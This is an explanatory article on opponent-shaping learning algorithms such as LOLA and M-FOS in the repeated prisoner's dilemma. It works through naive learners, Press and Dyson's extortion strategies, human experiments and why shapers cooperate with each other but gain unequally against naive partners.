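# Why opponent-shaping agents cooperate with each other and exploit naive learners

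## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and agents that learn in it

Opponent shaping is a family of methods for training agents alongside other learning agents. An ordinary learner looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward against its partner's current behaviour. An opponent-shaping agent, or shaper, chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the partner will learn next. Most of the research uses small games in which two players can do well together but each has a reason to take advantage of the other.

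*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first opponent-shaping method, LOLA, and tested it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation pays each player -1 a round and full defection pays -2. Two LOLA agents earned -1.04 each, close to the payoff for full cooperation. When a LOLA agent played a simpler learner, it earned -1.28 and its partner earned -1.54. It is puzzling that the same update rule produced both the equal and the unequal payoffs.

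### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues chose (the first number in each cell goes to the agent, the second to its partner), the game looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
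| **Agent defects** | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Defecting gives 0 instead of -1 if the partner cooperates, and -2 instead of -3 if the partner defects. Two self-interested players who play only once therefore both defect and get -2 each, although each would get -1 if both cooperated.

The table can be read more simply as a game in which everyone starts from -2 and a player who cooperates gives up 1 point to give the partner 2. Biologists call this version the donation game. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that, over a long series of rounds, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on when. This holds because the two payoffs for matching moves add up to the same total as the two for mismatched moves,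 which is -3 here.

In a repeated game, a player can respond to earlier rounds. A *memory-one* strategy responds only to the last round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A *reactive* strategy is a memory-one strategy that ignores the player's own last move and responds only to the partner's. The pair (a, b) describes it, where a is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and b is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Always defecting is (0, 0) and always cooperating is (1, 1).

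Tit-for-tat is (1, 0) with a cooperative first move, so it starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. Two tit-for-tat players earn -1 each per round, and neither can gain by switching to another strategy. Two players who always defect earn -2 each, and neither of them can gain by switching either. The endlessly repeated game has infinitely many such equilibria, so game theory alone does not determine where two learning agents will end up, which depends on how they learn.

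### Naive learners

The standard baseline is the *naive learner*. After each stretch of play it works out how its own payoff would change if it nudged each of its probabilities up or down, and then moves them all a small step in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. This is gradient ascent. If θ1 and θ2 are the two agents' parameters, V1 is the first agent's payoff and δ is a step size, the update is

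θ1 ← θ1 + δ · (gradient of V1 with respect to θ1, with θ2 held fixed)

A learner is naive if it treats its opponent's policy as fixed when it computes its own update. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. The assumption is false whenever the opponent is also learning, and the naive learner never corrects for that.

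Two naive learners do badly together. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, each earned -1.99, almost the payoff of permanent defection. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports -1.98 from its own runs.

### A small model

Two numbers are enough to see why. Let the first agent cooperate in a long-run share p of the rounds and its partner in a share q. Each pays 1 for its own cooperation and receives 2 for the other's, so

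V1 = -2 + 2q - p

V2 = -2 + 2p - q

Now let the first agent play a reactive strategy (a, b). It cooperates with probability a in the share q of rounds that follow the partner's cooperation, and with probability b in the rest, which gives

p = b + (a - b)q

Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this line the player's response function. Its slope, a - b, measures how strongly the agent's cooperation depends on the partner's. Take the simplest possible partner, one that cooperates at a rate q regardless of what happens and adjusts only that rate. Putting the line into V2 gives

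V2 = -2 + 2b + [2(a - b) - 1]q

so the partner's gradient is 2(a - b) - 1. An extra unit of cooperation costs the partner 1 and brings back 2(a - b). The partner learns to cooperate only when a - b exceeds 1/2.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the general form of this threshold, which is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it provides. They also show that the threshold holds when the partner has a reactive strategy of its own. Gradient ascent then raises both of the partner's probabilities when the first agent's a - b is above the threshold and lowers both when it is below.

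Tit-for-tat has the steepest possible slope, a - b = 1. Its partner's gradient is then +1 everywhere, so a naive learner comes to cooperate fully, and both sides earn -1. But if an agent always cooperates, its slope is zero and its partner's gradient is -1, so the partner learns to defect.

A worked example shows how much can hang on the slope. Suppose the partner starts at q = 0.5, and compare an agent playing (0.9, 0.2) with one playing (0.7, 0.4). Both cooperate 55% of the time at the start. Both earn -1.55, and their partners earn -1.40. On current payoffs there is nothing to choose between them. Then let the partner take five gradient steps with a step size of 0.25, while the agent keeps its strategy:

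| Agent's strategy | a - b | Partner's gradient | Partner's final q | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | +0.4 | 1 | -0.90 | -1.20 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | -0.4 | 0 | -2.40 | -1.20 |

The partner's payoff improves from -1.40 to -1.20 under either strategy, but the agent's payoff differs between them by 1.5 points a round, more than the gap between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A naive learner comparing the two strategies at the start would rate them equal, because the difference comes entirely from what the partner learns afterwards.

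### Why two naive learners end up defecting

If both agents start with random strategies, a and b are equal on average, so the typical slope is about zero. When a and b are drawn uniformly, only one strategy in eight has a slope above 1/2. In most pairs, therefore, each agent starts with a partner that reciprocates too little to make cooperation worthwhile, so both agents learn to cooperate less.

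Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas also show how the decline proceeds. A learner changes a in proportion to how often its partner cooperates, and b in proportion to how often its partner defects. As defection spreads, b falls quickly to zero while a barely changes, because the partner rarely cooperates. If both agents' a has dropped below 1/2 by then, neither has any reason to start cooperating again. The only thing that could help is a steeper response, which would change what the partner learns, but the naive gradient has no term for that effect.

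A pair of gradient learners usually ends in mutual defection, but not always. Fujimoto and Kaneko ran a closely related learning rule from a grid of starting points and found that, for payoffs of a type that includes the ones used here, the pair ends in full defection or full cooperation depending on where it starts. Q-learning, a different algorithm, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, if those estimates start high enough, two Q-learners pass through a policy of always defecting and end up cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 gradient learners, each of which adjusted to all the others at once. With identical learning rates the population went to permanent defection, but with varied rates it settled near a forgiving form of tit-for-tat,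 because slow learners still had a high a when everyone's b had collapsed. None of these agents is a shaper, so cooperation on its own is weak evidence of shaping.

### How far the model holds

The model is exact for these payoffs in an endless game without discounting. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) proves that any finite-memory opponent of a reactive strategy can be replaced by one that cooperates unconditionally at the same overall rate, without changing either player's long-run payoff. A single number q is therefore enough to describe even a complicated partner. The proof requires payoffs that are the sum of a part due to each player's move, as in the donation game.

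Experiments depart from these conditions in two ways. Foerster and colleagues discount the future by a factor of 0.96 per round, which raises the threshold for a - b only slightly, from 0.50 to about 0.52, because the reward for cooperating arrives one round late. The more important difference is that their agents have full memory-one strategies, which may depend on the agent's own last move, so p need not be a straight-line function of q. The model is still good at predicting which way a partner will learn, but it predicts exact scores poorly.

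Because V1 and V2 both change linearly with q, a reactive agent ties its partner's payoff to its own in a fixed linear relation. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) sets out this relation for the donation game. Extortion strategies are the case where the relation favours the agent.

### Unequal gain and exploitation

Researchers use "exploit" loosely. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA in their conclusion as a way to exploit a naive learner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use the word for an agent that obtains a higher share of the reward than its partner. The word covers two different outcomes, which can be distinguished using the payoffs for mutual defection (-2) and mutual cooperation (-1).

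*Unequal gain* means that both agents do better than under mutual defection, but the shaper does better than its partner. *Exploitation* means that, compared with mutual cooperation, the shaper earns more and its partner earns less. In this game the shaper's score is enough to check for exploitation. Adding the two payoff formulas gives V1 + V2 = -4 + p + q, which is at most -2, so if one player averages more than the mutual cooperation payoff of -1, the other must average less.

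LOLA's -1.28 against -1.54 is only unequal gain, because both scores are above -2 and the LOLA agent's is still below -1. M-FOS, a later shaper that Lu and colleagues built, earned -0.51 against a naive learner, which got -2.14. That is exploitation but not unequal gain, because the naive learner scored below the mutual-defection payoff of -2. An outcome can also be both, as in the worked example, where the (0.9, 0.2) agent finished on -0.90 and its partner on -1.20.

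On these numbers, a LOLA agent does better against another LOLA agent (-1.04) than against a naive learner (-1.28). An M-FOS agent does better against a naive learner (-0.51) than against a copy of itself (-1.01), so its gain over the mutual defection score of -2 is about 50% larger with the naive learner (1.49 compared with 0.99). A naive learner scores about -2 against another naive learner. Playing LOLA instead raises its score to -1.54, while playing M-FOS lowers it to -2.14.

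### Different payoff scales

Scores from different papers are often not directly comparable, because authors write the game with different numbers:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | -1 | -2 | 0 | -3 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 2 | -1 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The game in the middle row comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). It is the LOLA game with 2 added to every payoff. Adding a constant doesn't change any gradient, so the model applies unchanged, and LOLA's scores against a naive learner would be 0.72 and 0.46.

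In the game Lee and colleagues use, a player's two payoffs for matching moves add up to 4 and the two for mismatched moves add up to 5, so the timing of cooperation now matters and the p, q formulas no longer hold exactly. Unequal results are also harder to interpret. When Fujimoto and Kaneko ran their learners with these payoffs, some pairs settled permanently into an arrangement where one player earned more than the other, even though both followed the same rule and neither was shaping the other.

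## Extortion by a fixed strategy: Press and Dyson's result

An agent can take more than an equal share from a naive learner by choosing the right strategy and never changing it. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. Some of these relations give the player a larger share while leaving full cooperation as the partner's best reply. Press and Dyson called this extortion. A naive learner that follows its own gradient therefore moves toward cooperation, which gives the player the larger share.

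### One dial from tit-for-tat to extortion

Suppose the agent plays a reactive strategy (a, 0), so that it never cooperates after a defection. Its response function is p = aq. The two players' gains over mutual defection are then

V1 + 2 = 2q - p = (2 - a)q

V2 + 2 = 2p - q = (2a - 1)q

Both gains are multiples of q, so q cancels when we divide one by the other:

V1 + 2 = χ(V2 + 2), where χ = (2 - a)/(2a - 1)

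The number χ is the *extortion factor*. It gives the agent's gain over mutual defection as a multiple of the partner's gain. The partner can change the size of both gains by cooperating more or less, but it can't change their ratio. For any a above 1/2 the partner's gain grows with q, so the partner does best by always cooperating. These are the payoffs when it does:

| a | Extortion factor χ | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Partner's gradient |
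|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| 4/5 | 2 | -0.80 | -1.40 | +0.60 |
| 5/7 | 3 | -0.71 | -1.57 | +0.43 |
| 3/5 | 7 | -0.60 | -1.80 | +0.20 |
| just above 1/2 | very large | close to -0.5 | close to -2 | close to 0 |

Tit-for-tat and extortion are the same kind of strategy with one parameter set differently. Both punish defection in the same way and teach a naive learner to cooperate, but the extortioner sometimes defects after its partner cooperates. In the table, every row after the first shows exploitation.

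The last column shows that partners learn to cooperate more slowly against greedier strategies. A partner that starts at q = 0 and learns with a step size of 0.25 reaches full cooperation in 4 steps against tit-for-tat, but needs 20 steps against a = 3/5. At a = 1/2, it has no reason to change q. Any strategy with a - b = 1/2 has this effect, because it fixes the partner's payoff at -2 + 2b regardless of what the partner does. Press and Dyson found that a player can set its partner's score anywhere between the mutual-defection and mutual-cooperation payoffs in this way, but has no comparable way of setting its own.

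### Why the partner cannot escape the relation

Press and Dyson proved their result for memory-one strategies in general. They wrote a weighted sum of the two long-run payoffs as a ratio of determinants. In the numerator's matrix, one column depends only on the agent's own cooperation probabilities, and the agent can choose those probabilities to make that column equal another. A matrix with two identical columns has a determinant of zero, so the weighted sum is also zero. This is why these strategies are called *zero-determinant strategies*.

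Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma games*, give a shorter proof, which is easy to follow for the strategy (a, 0). Consider how the agent's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. After each of the four possible outcomes, the change equals

(2a - 1)/3 × (agent's payoff + 2) - (2 - a)/3 × (partner's payoff + 2)

with the payoffs taken from the round just played. After mutual cooperation, for example, both brackets equal 1 and the formula gives a - 1, which is right: the agent has just cooperated and will now do so with probability a. A probability cannot keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game these changes average out to zero. Setting the average of the formula to zero gives the extortion relation.

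This argument does not depend on the partner's strategy, so the same relation holds even if the partner has a longer memory or changes strategy during the game.

Discounting means a copycat is no longer exactly fair, because the opening move keeps some weight. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, a copycat that opens with defection has p = 0.96q, which makes it a mild extortioner with a factor of 1.13. One that opens with cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, is slightly generous instead. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that tit-for-tat can enforce exactly equal payoffs only when the horizon is infinite.

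### A naive learner against a fixed extortioner

Press and Dyson used the same payoffs as Lee and colleagues, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. With these payoffs, an extortioner has to take its own last move into account. Their example with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected, 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, it earns 3.73 and the partner earns 1.91.

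Press and Dyson ran a naive learner, which they call an "evolutionary" player, against a fixed extortioner with χ = 5. They tried ten versions, which differed in how easily the learner could change each of its four probabilities. In all ten, the extortioner ended at its maximum score of 3.94 and the learner at 1.59. Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens, but in their many other runs the learner never got stuck before the extortioner reached its maximum. M-FOS later rediscovered extortion by training against naive learners.

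A partner that understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing only lowers the partner's own payoff.

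### Two extortioners

Extortion fails when both players try it. If two agents play (a, 0) with a below 1, each must cooperate a times as often as the other in the long run, which is possible only if neither cooperates. If both play (5/7, 0) and start by cooperating, each cooperates only about 3% of the time after ten rounds, and both earn -2 in the long run. An extortioner gets the same result against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat returns every defection and the extortioner adds new ones.

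So extortion by itself cannot explain why two LOLA agents earned -1.04 each. But mutual extortion is not an equilibrium, because an agent facing an opponent fixed at the extortionate strategy (5/7, 0) can raise its payoff from -2 to -1.57 by always cooperating. Learning can therefore lead agents away from extortion, and Meulemans and colleagues later built learners that make this move to cooperation.

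### Extortion in evolving populations

In a population where successful strategies spread, an extortioner that does well soon meets more extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations whose members tend to copy players with higher payoffs and occasionally try another strategy. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 3. Extortioners maintained their numbers only in very small populations, up to about ten players.

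In larger populations, extortioners still helped cooperation evolve. Hilbe and colleagues started with unconditional defectors and players of *win-stay, lose-shift*, a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. This population defected most of the time. Once extortioners are added, they can become common by chance, because an extortioner among defectors earns exactly what a defector earns. Win-stay, lose-shift players then do better than the extortioners around them, because they cooperate with one another and still earn a little from each extortioner. They take over, and most of the population ends up cooperating.

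Extortion can do better when the two players come from separate populations, because an extortioner then never plays against members of its own population. Hilbe and colleagues modelled 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (organisms living inside the host), all cooperating at the start. When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they first gained by defecting, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion and the symbionts came to cooperate with them. Compared with mutual defection, the hosts ended up gaining on average more than ten times as much as the symbionts.

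Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. Speed matters here because an extortioner whose partner has become fully cooperative can earn more by defecting outright. If it switches to defection quickly, the partner stops cooperating and the gain disappears. A slow adapter keeps its strategy stable long enough for the fast one to treat it as part of the environment. Press and Dyson's extortioner, which never adapts, is the limiting case.

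Within a single population, a strategy can also be generous. The strategy (1, b) always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability b after its partner defects. An agent playing (1, 2/7) falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by three times as much as its partner does, whereas an extortioner playing (5/7, 0) gains three times as much as its partner over the mutual-defection payoff. Both strategies have a - b = 5/7, so they give a naive learner the same gradient towards cooperation, but they differ in which player earns less when the partner cooperates less than fully. Two generous players earn -1 each, while two extortioners earn -2 each.

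Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that this difference decides the outcome in all but the smallest populations. When populations of 100 players started with extortion and could use only zero-determinant strategies, they evolved to generosity. When all memory-one strategies were available, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

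Stewart and Plotkin proved that, under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy in a large population resists every invader only if its player loses at most about twice as much as the partner. With the payoffs used here, b can be at most about 0.2, so (1, 2/7) is too forgiving.

### Extortion against people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested fixed extortion strategies on people. Sixty students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or what they were playing against. Each player got €0.30 a round if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got €0.50 and the cooperator got nothing. Two programs were extortioners, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were their generous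 counterparts.

| Program | Program's payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

Both extortioners earned more than the students they played, as the theory requires. The strong extortioner earned roughly half of the €0.37 or so a round it would have earned against a fully cooperative partner, while the students playing it earned about €0.13. Students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with extortioners, compared with 67.7% with generous programs. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten, while cooperation with extortioners barely changed. By the end, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all.

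A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less with the strong extortioner gave up about €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the withheld cooperation as punishment, and more than half the participants said that concern for equality had influenced them. Sixty rounds may also have been too few for students to work out what a randomising program was doing, but that alone would not explain the result, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

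Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, separated the two explanations. They had 256 students play against the strong extortioner or the strong generous program for either 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that the opponent was a computer. Among students who were not told, the generous program earned more than the extortioner, by a wider margin over 500 rounds than over 60. Among those who were told, the two programs did about equally well over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortioner averaged 2.943 a round and the generous program 2.263. In the last 60 of those rounds the extortioner averaged 3.127, more than the 3 that mutual cooperation pays.

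People therefore behaved much like naive learners when they had time to learn and knew there was nobody to punish. Extra time by itself didn't make them give in, which suggests that the students in the earlier experiment weren't merely slow to learn.

### Partners that refuse extortion

Refusing extortion can be profitable if the extortioner, rather than its opponent, adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. They call these strategies *unbending* and found that they include generous zero-determinant strategies and win-stay, lose-shift.

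Against the generous strategy (1, 2/7), an extortioner playing (5/7, 0) earns -1.25 and the generous player earns -1.75. The extortioner earns more than its partner, but less than the -1 it would earn by switching to tit-for-tat. Its payoff rises steadily as a goes from 1/2 to 1, so an extortioner that adjusts a to raise its own payoff ends up offering an equal split. The player whose strategy stays fixed again determines the outcome, but here that player is the generous one.

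Chen and Fu also found that an extortioner is guaranteed to score at least as much as its partner only if a lone defector's payoff plus a lone cooperator's payoff is more than twice the mutual-defection payoff. The standard game meets this condition, since the first sum is -3 and twice the mutual-defection payoff is -4. In games that don't meet it, a player using win-stay, lose-shift can outscore an extortioner.

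When people choose their own strategies, whether extortion succeeds depends on their incentives. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that human extortioners kept extorting despite resistance when they got a bonus for beating their partner. Without the bonus, they earned less than generous players.

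Unequal power helps extortioners as well. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 more powerful players in one treatment extorted their partners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, against 22.1 for the powerful players who did not, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The extortioners' partners still cooperated no less than the partners of players who treated them fairly. Because the players chose whether to extort, some of the gap in earnings may come from differences between the players.

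## LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma: one gradient with two parts

Press and Dyson derived their extortion strategies mathematically and then held them fixed, whereas a LOLA agent starts from a random strategy and improves it by gradient ascent. A naive learner does the same, but LOLA's gradient has an extra term for the effect of the agent's behaviour on what its partner learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, adding that term changes the usual outcome from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

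### Looking one step ahead

A naive learner raises V1(θ1, θ2), its payoff against the partner's current strategy. Foerster and colleagues have the agent raise V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) instead, which is its payoff after the partner has taken one more learning step, Δθ2. They assume that the partner is naive, so this step follows the gradient of the partner's own payoff:

Δθ2 = η · ∂V2/∂θ2

Here η is the learning rate that the agent assumes for its partner. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives

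V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 · ∂V1/∂θ2

The agent then differentiates this expression with respect to its own parameters and moves uphill with step size δ. The resulting update is

θ1 ← θ1 + δ · ∂V1/∂θ1 + δη · (∂V1/∂θ2) · (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

The part with δ alone is the naive learner's gradient, or the *own-payoff term*. The part with δη is the *shaping term*, which is the product of two factors. The first, ∂V1/∂θ2, measures how much the agent gains when the partner's strategy changes. The second, a cross-derivative, measures how the agent's strategy alters the partner's incentive to change.

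OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), a short account of LOLA by the same research team, describes this as self-interest "that incorporates the goals of others", which is true only in a narrow sense. The partner's payoff V2 appears in the update only because the agent needs it to predict what the partner will learn, and nothing in the update rewards the agent for increasing V2.

The second part of the expansion is a product of two factors that both depend on θ1, so its full derivative has two terms. Foerster and colleagues also drop the term for how the agent's own strategy changes the value of the partner's step, to concentrate on the direction in which the partner learns. Later implementations often skip the Taylor expansion and differentiate V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) directly, which keeps that term. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) do this in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning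 Awareness* and find that it usually gives better and more consistent results. LOLA scores from different papers can therefore come from slightly different update rules.

### Why LOLA does nothing in a single round

Suppose the two agents play only once, and each has a single parameter, its probability of cooperating (p for the agent, q for its partner). The partner's payoff is V2 = -2 + 2p - q, so its incentive to cooperate more is ∂V2/∂q = -1 for every value of p. The agent can raise its partner's payoff by cooperating, but it can't change the partner's incentive. The cross-derivative is therefore zero, and so is the shaping term. Without that term, a LOLA agent updates as a naive learner does and learns to defect.

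With the payoffs that Lee and colleagues use, the partner's incentive to cooperate is -1 - p, which falls as the agent cooperates more. The shaping term is therefore nonzero, but it gives the agent an additional reason to defect.

So a shaper in this game needs to make its cooperation depend on its partner's. It can do this when the game is repeated, by responding to what happened in the last round.

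### A worked gradient in the repeated game

The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from Foerster and colleagues. It uses the small model from earlier, in which the agent plays a reactive strategy (a, b) and its naive partner cooperates at a rate q regardless of what happens. The payoffs are

V1 = -2 + 2q - b - (a - b)q

V2 = -2 + 2b + [2(a - b) - 1]q

An extra unit of q is worth 2 - (a - b) to the agent, which is the first factor of the shaping term. The partner's incentive to raise q is 2(a - b) - 1. This goes up by 2 for each unit of a and down by 2 for each unit of b, which gives the second factor. Multiplying them gives the following directions of change:

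| | Own-payoff term | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a | -q | +2η(2 - (a - b)) |
| Change in b | -(1 - q) | -2η(2 - (a - b)) |

The own-payoff term lowers both probabilities, because cooperating reduces the agent's immediate payoff whatever the partner did last. The shaping term raises a and lowers b, and it is never zero, since a - b is at most 1. Both terms therefore teach the agent to punish defection by lowering b, but they have opposite effects on a, which determines how often the agent rewards cooperation.

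The strategy (0.7, 0.4) from the earlier example has a slope of 0.3, so the partner learned to defect. With q = 0.5, a naive learner lowers a and b by equal amounts, and the slope stays at 0.3. For a LOLA agent with η = 0.5, the change in a is proportional to -0.5 + 1.7 = 1.2 and the change in b to -0.5 - 1.7 = -2.2. One step with δ = 0.1 takes the agent to (0.82, 0.18), which has a slope of 0.64. This is above the threshold of 1/2, so the partner starts learning to cooperate.

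If both agents keep learning in small steps, b always falls to 0. What happens to a depends on η. Once the partner cooperates fully (q = 1), the change in a is proportional to -1 + 2η(2 - a), which is zero at

a = 2 - 1/(2η)

Since a is a probability, it stops at 1 if the formula gives more than that. The pair settles as follows:

| Assumed learning rate η | a | q | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
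|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | -1.55 | -2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | -1.10 | -2 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 | -0.50 | -2 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | -0.75 | -1.50 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |

In the last row the agent has learned tit-for-tat. With η = 0.4 it has learned extortion with a factor of 2.5. Below η = 1/3 the formula for full cooperation does not apply, because *a* would drop below 1/2 and the partner would start to defect. The pair instead settles where *a* is exactly 1/2 and the partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The partner then cooperates in a fraction 3η of the rounds and earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

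In this model, when η is above 1/3, a stronger shaping term makes the agent fairer. The shaping term by itself pushes the agent to tit-for-tat. The own-payoff term pulls it back towards extortion, because an agent whose partner cooperates anyway increases its own payoff each time it defects. The inequality therefore comes from the own-payoff term, although the agent needs some shaping to get any cooperation at all.

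### Why two LOLA agents behave differently

The model needs a small change for self-play, because the partner also responds. If s is the slope of the partner's response, the own-payoff term for a is (2s - 1)q times a positive number. For an unconditional partner, s is 0 and the term is negative, as before. When s is above 1/2, the term is positive, because each time the agent withholds cooperation, it loses more from the partner's response than it saves.

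If two LOLA agents both start with a = b = 0.5, each agent's own-payoff term is -0.5 on both probabilities, while its shaping term is +2η on a and -2η on b. If η is above 1/4, a rises and b falls, so both agents' responses become steeper. Once both slopes pass 1/2, the own-payoff term on a turns positive too, and at that point neither term pushes the agents towards extortion.

A naive partner doesn't develop this protection. If it starts at 0.5 on both probabilities and faces a steep response, it raises both. Its b never drops below 0.5, so its slope never exceeds 1/2, and the LOLA agent can keep profiting from occasional defection. The same own-payoff term therefore moves a LOLA agent away from fair reciprocity with a naive learner and towards it with another LOLA agent.

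When two LOLA agents play each other, each predicts the other's learning step as if the other were a naive learner, but both are shaping. Lu and colleagues identify this inconsistency as a basic flaw in the method. It does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but can be disastrous in games such as Chicken.

### Results from pairs of the same kind

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind, and every agent used a full memory-one strategy. In one version, the agents calculated payoffs and gradients exactly, which requires knowing the partner's strategy and payoffs. In the other, the agents estimated the gradients from batches of sampled games.

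| Pair | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | -1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | -1.06 | 0.19 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | -1.98 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | -1.17 | 0.34 |

The percentages are not the share of runs that ended in cooperation. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated fully, their average reward would have been about -1.8, but it was -1.98. The sampled naive learners scored 20.0% with no measurable variation in reward, so essentially all of them defected. The measure may stay above zero because an agent that always defects also defects after a defection, as tit-for-tat does. The rewards are clearer evidence. Exact LOLA pairs averaged close to the -1 of full cooperation, with a few less successful runs among them. Sampling noise made the outcome less reliable.

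According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised to see LOLA agents rediscover tit-for-tat. Nobody had programmed them to prefer reciprocity. The result is less surprising once the gradient is written out, because a term that raises a and lowers b leads to tit-for-tat if nothing stops it. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, when strategies started close to random and η was large enough, LOLA also always moved towards cooperating if and only if the partner had just cooperated.

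Other groups have reproduced the scores. Lee and colleagues got -1.04 for a pair of LOLA agents and -1.98 for a naive pair, and Lu and colleagues got -1.09 for a LOLA pair.

### LOLA against a naive learner

Foerster and colleagues then let different kinds of learner play each other, using exact gradients. They included a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner is an ordinary LOLA agent and anticipates the partner's LOLA step. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent named on the left:

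| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | -1.99, -1.99 | -1.54, -1.28 | -1.46, -1.46 |
| **LOLA** | -1.28, -1.54 | -1.04, -1.04 | -1.14, -1.17 |

In this experiment, the LOLA agent scored 0.71 more per round than an agent in a pair of naive learners, and its naive partner scored 0.45 more. The gains were unequal, but the LOLA agent didn't exploit its partner, because it still scored below the -1 per round that each agent gets from mutual cooperation. People nonetheless often cite the experiment as proof that LOLA exploits naive learners.

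Solving the two payoff formulas for p and q shows that, on average, the naive learner cooperated in about 63% of rounds and the LOLA agent in about 55%. In a pair of LOLA agents, both cooperated in about 96%. So LOLA lost most of its potential payoff against the naive learner because both agents often failed to cooperate. Averages over runs can't show whether every run ended in partial cooperation or some ended in extortion and others in defection. They do rule out a mixture of only full cooperation and full defection, because both of those outcomes give the two players equal payoffs.

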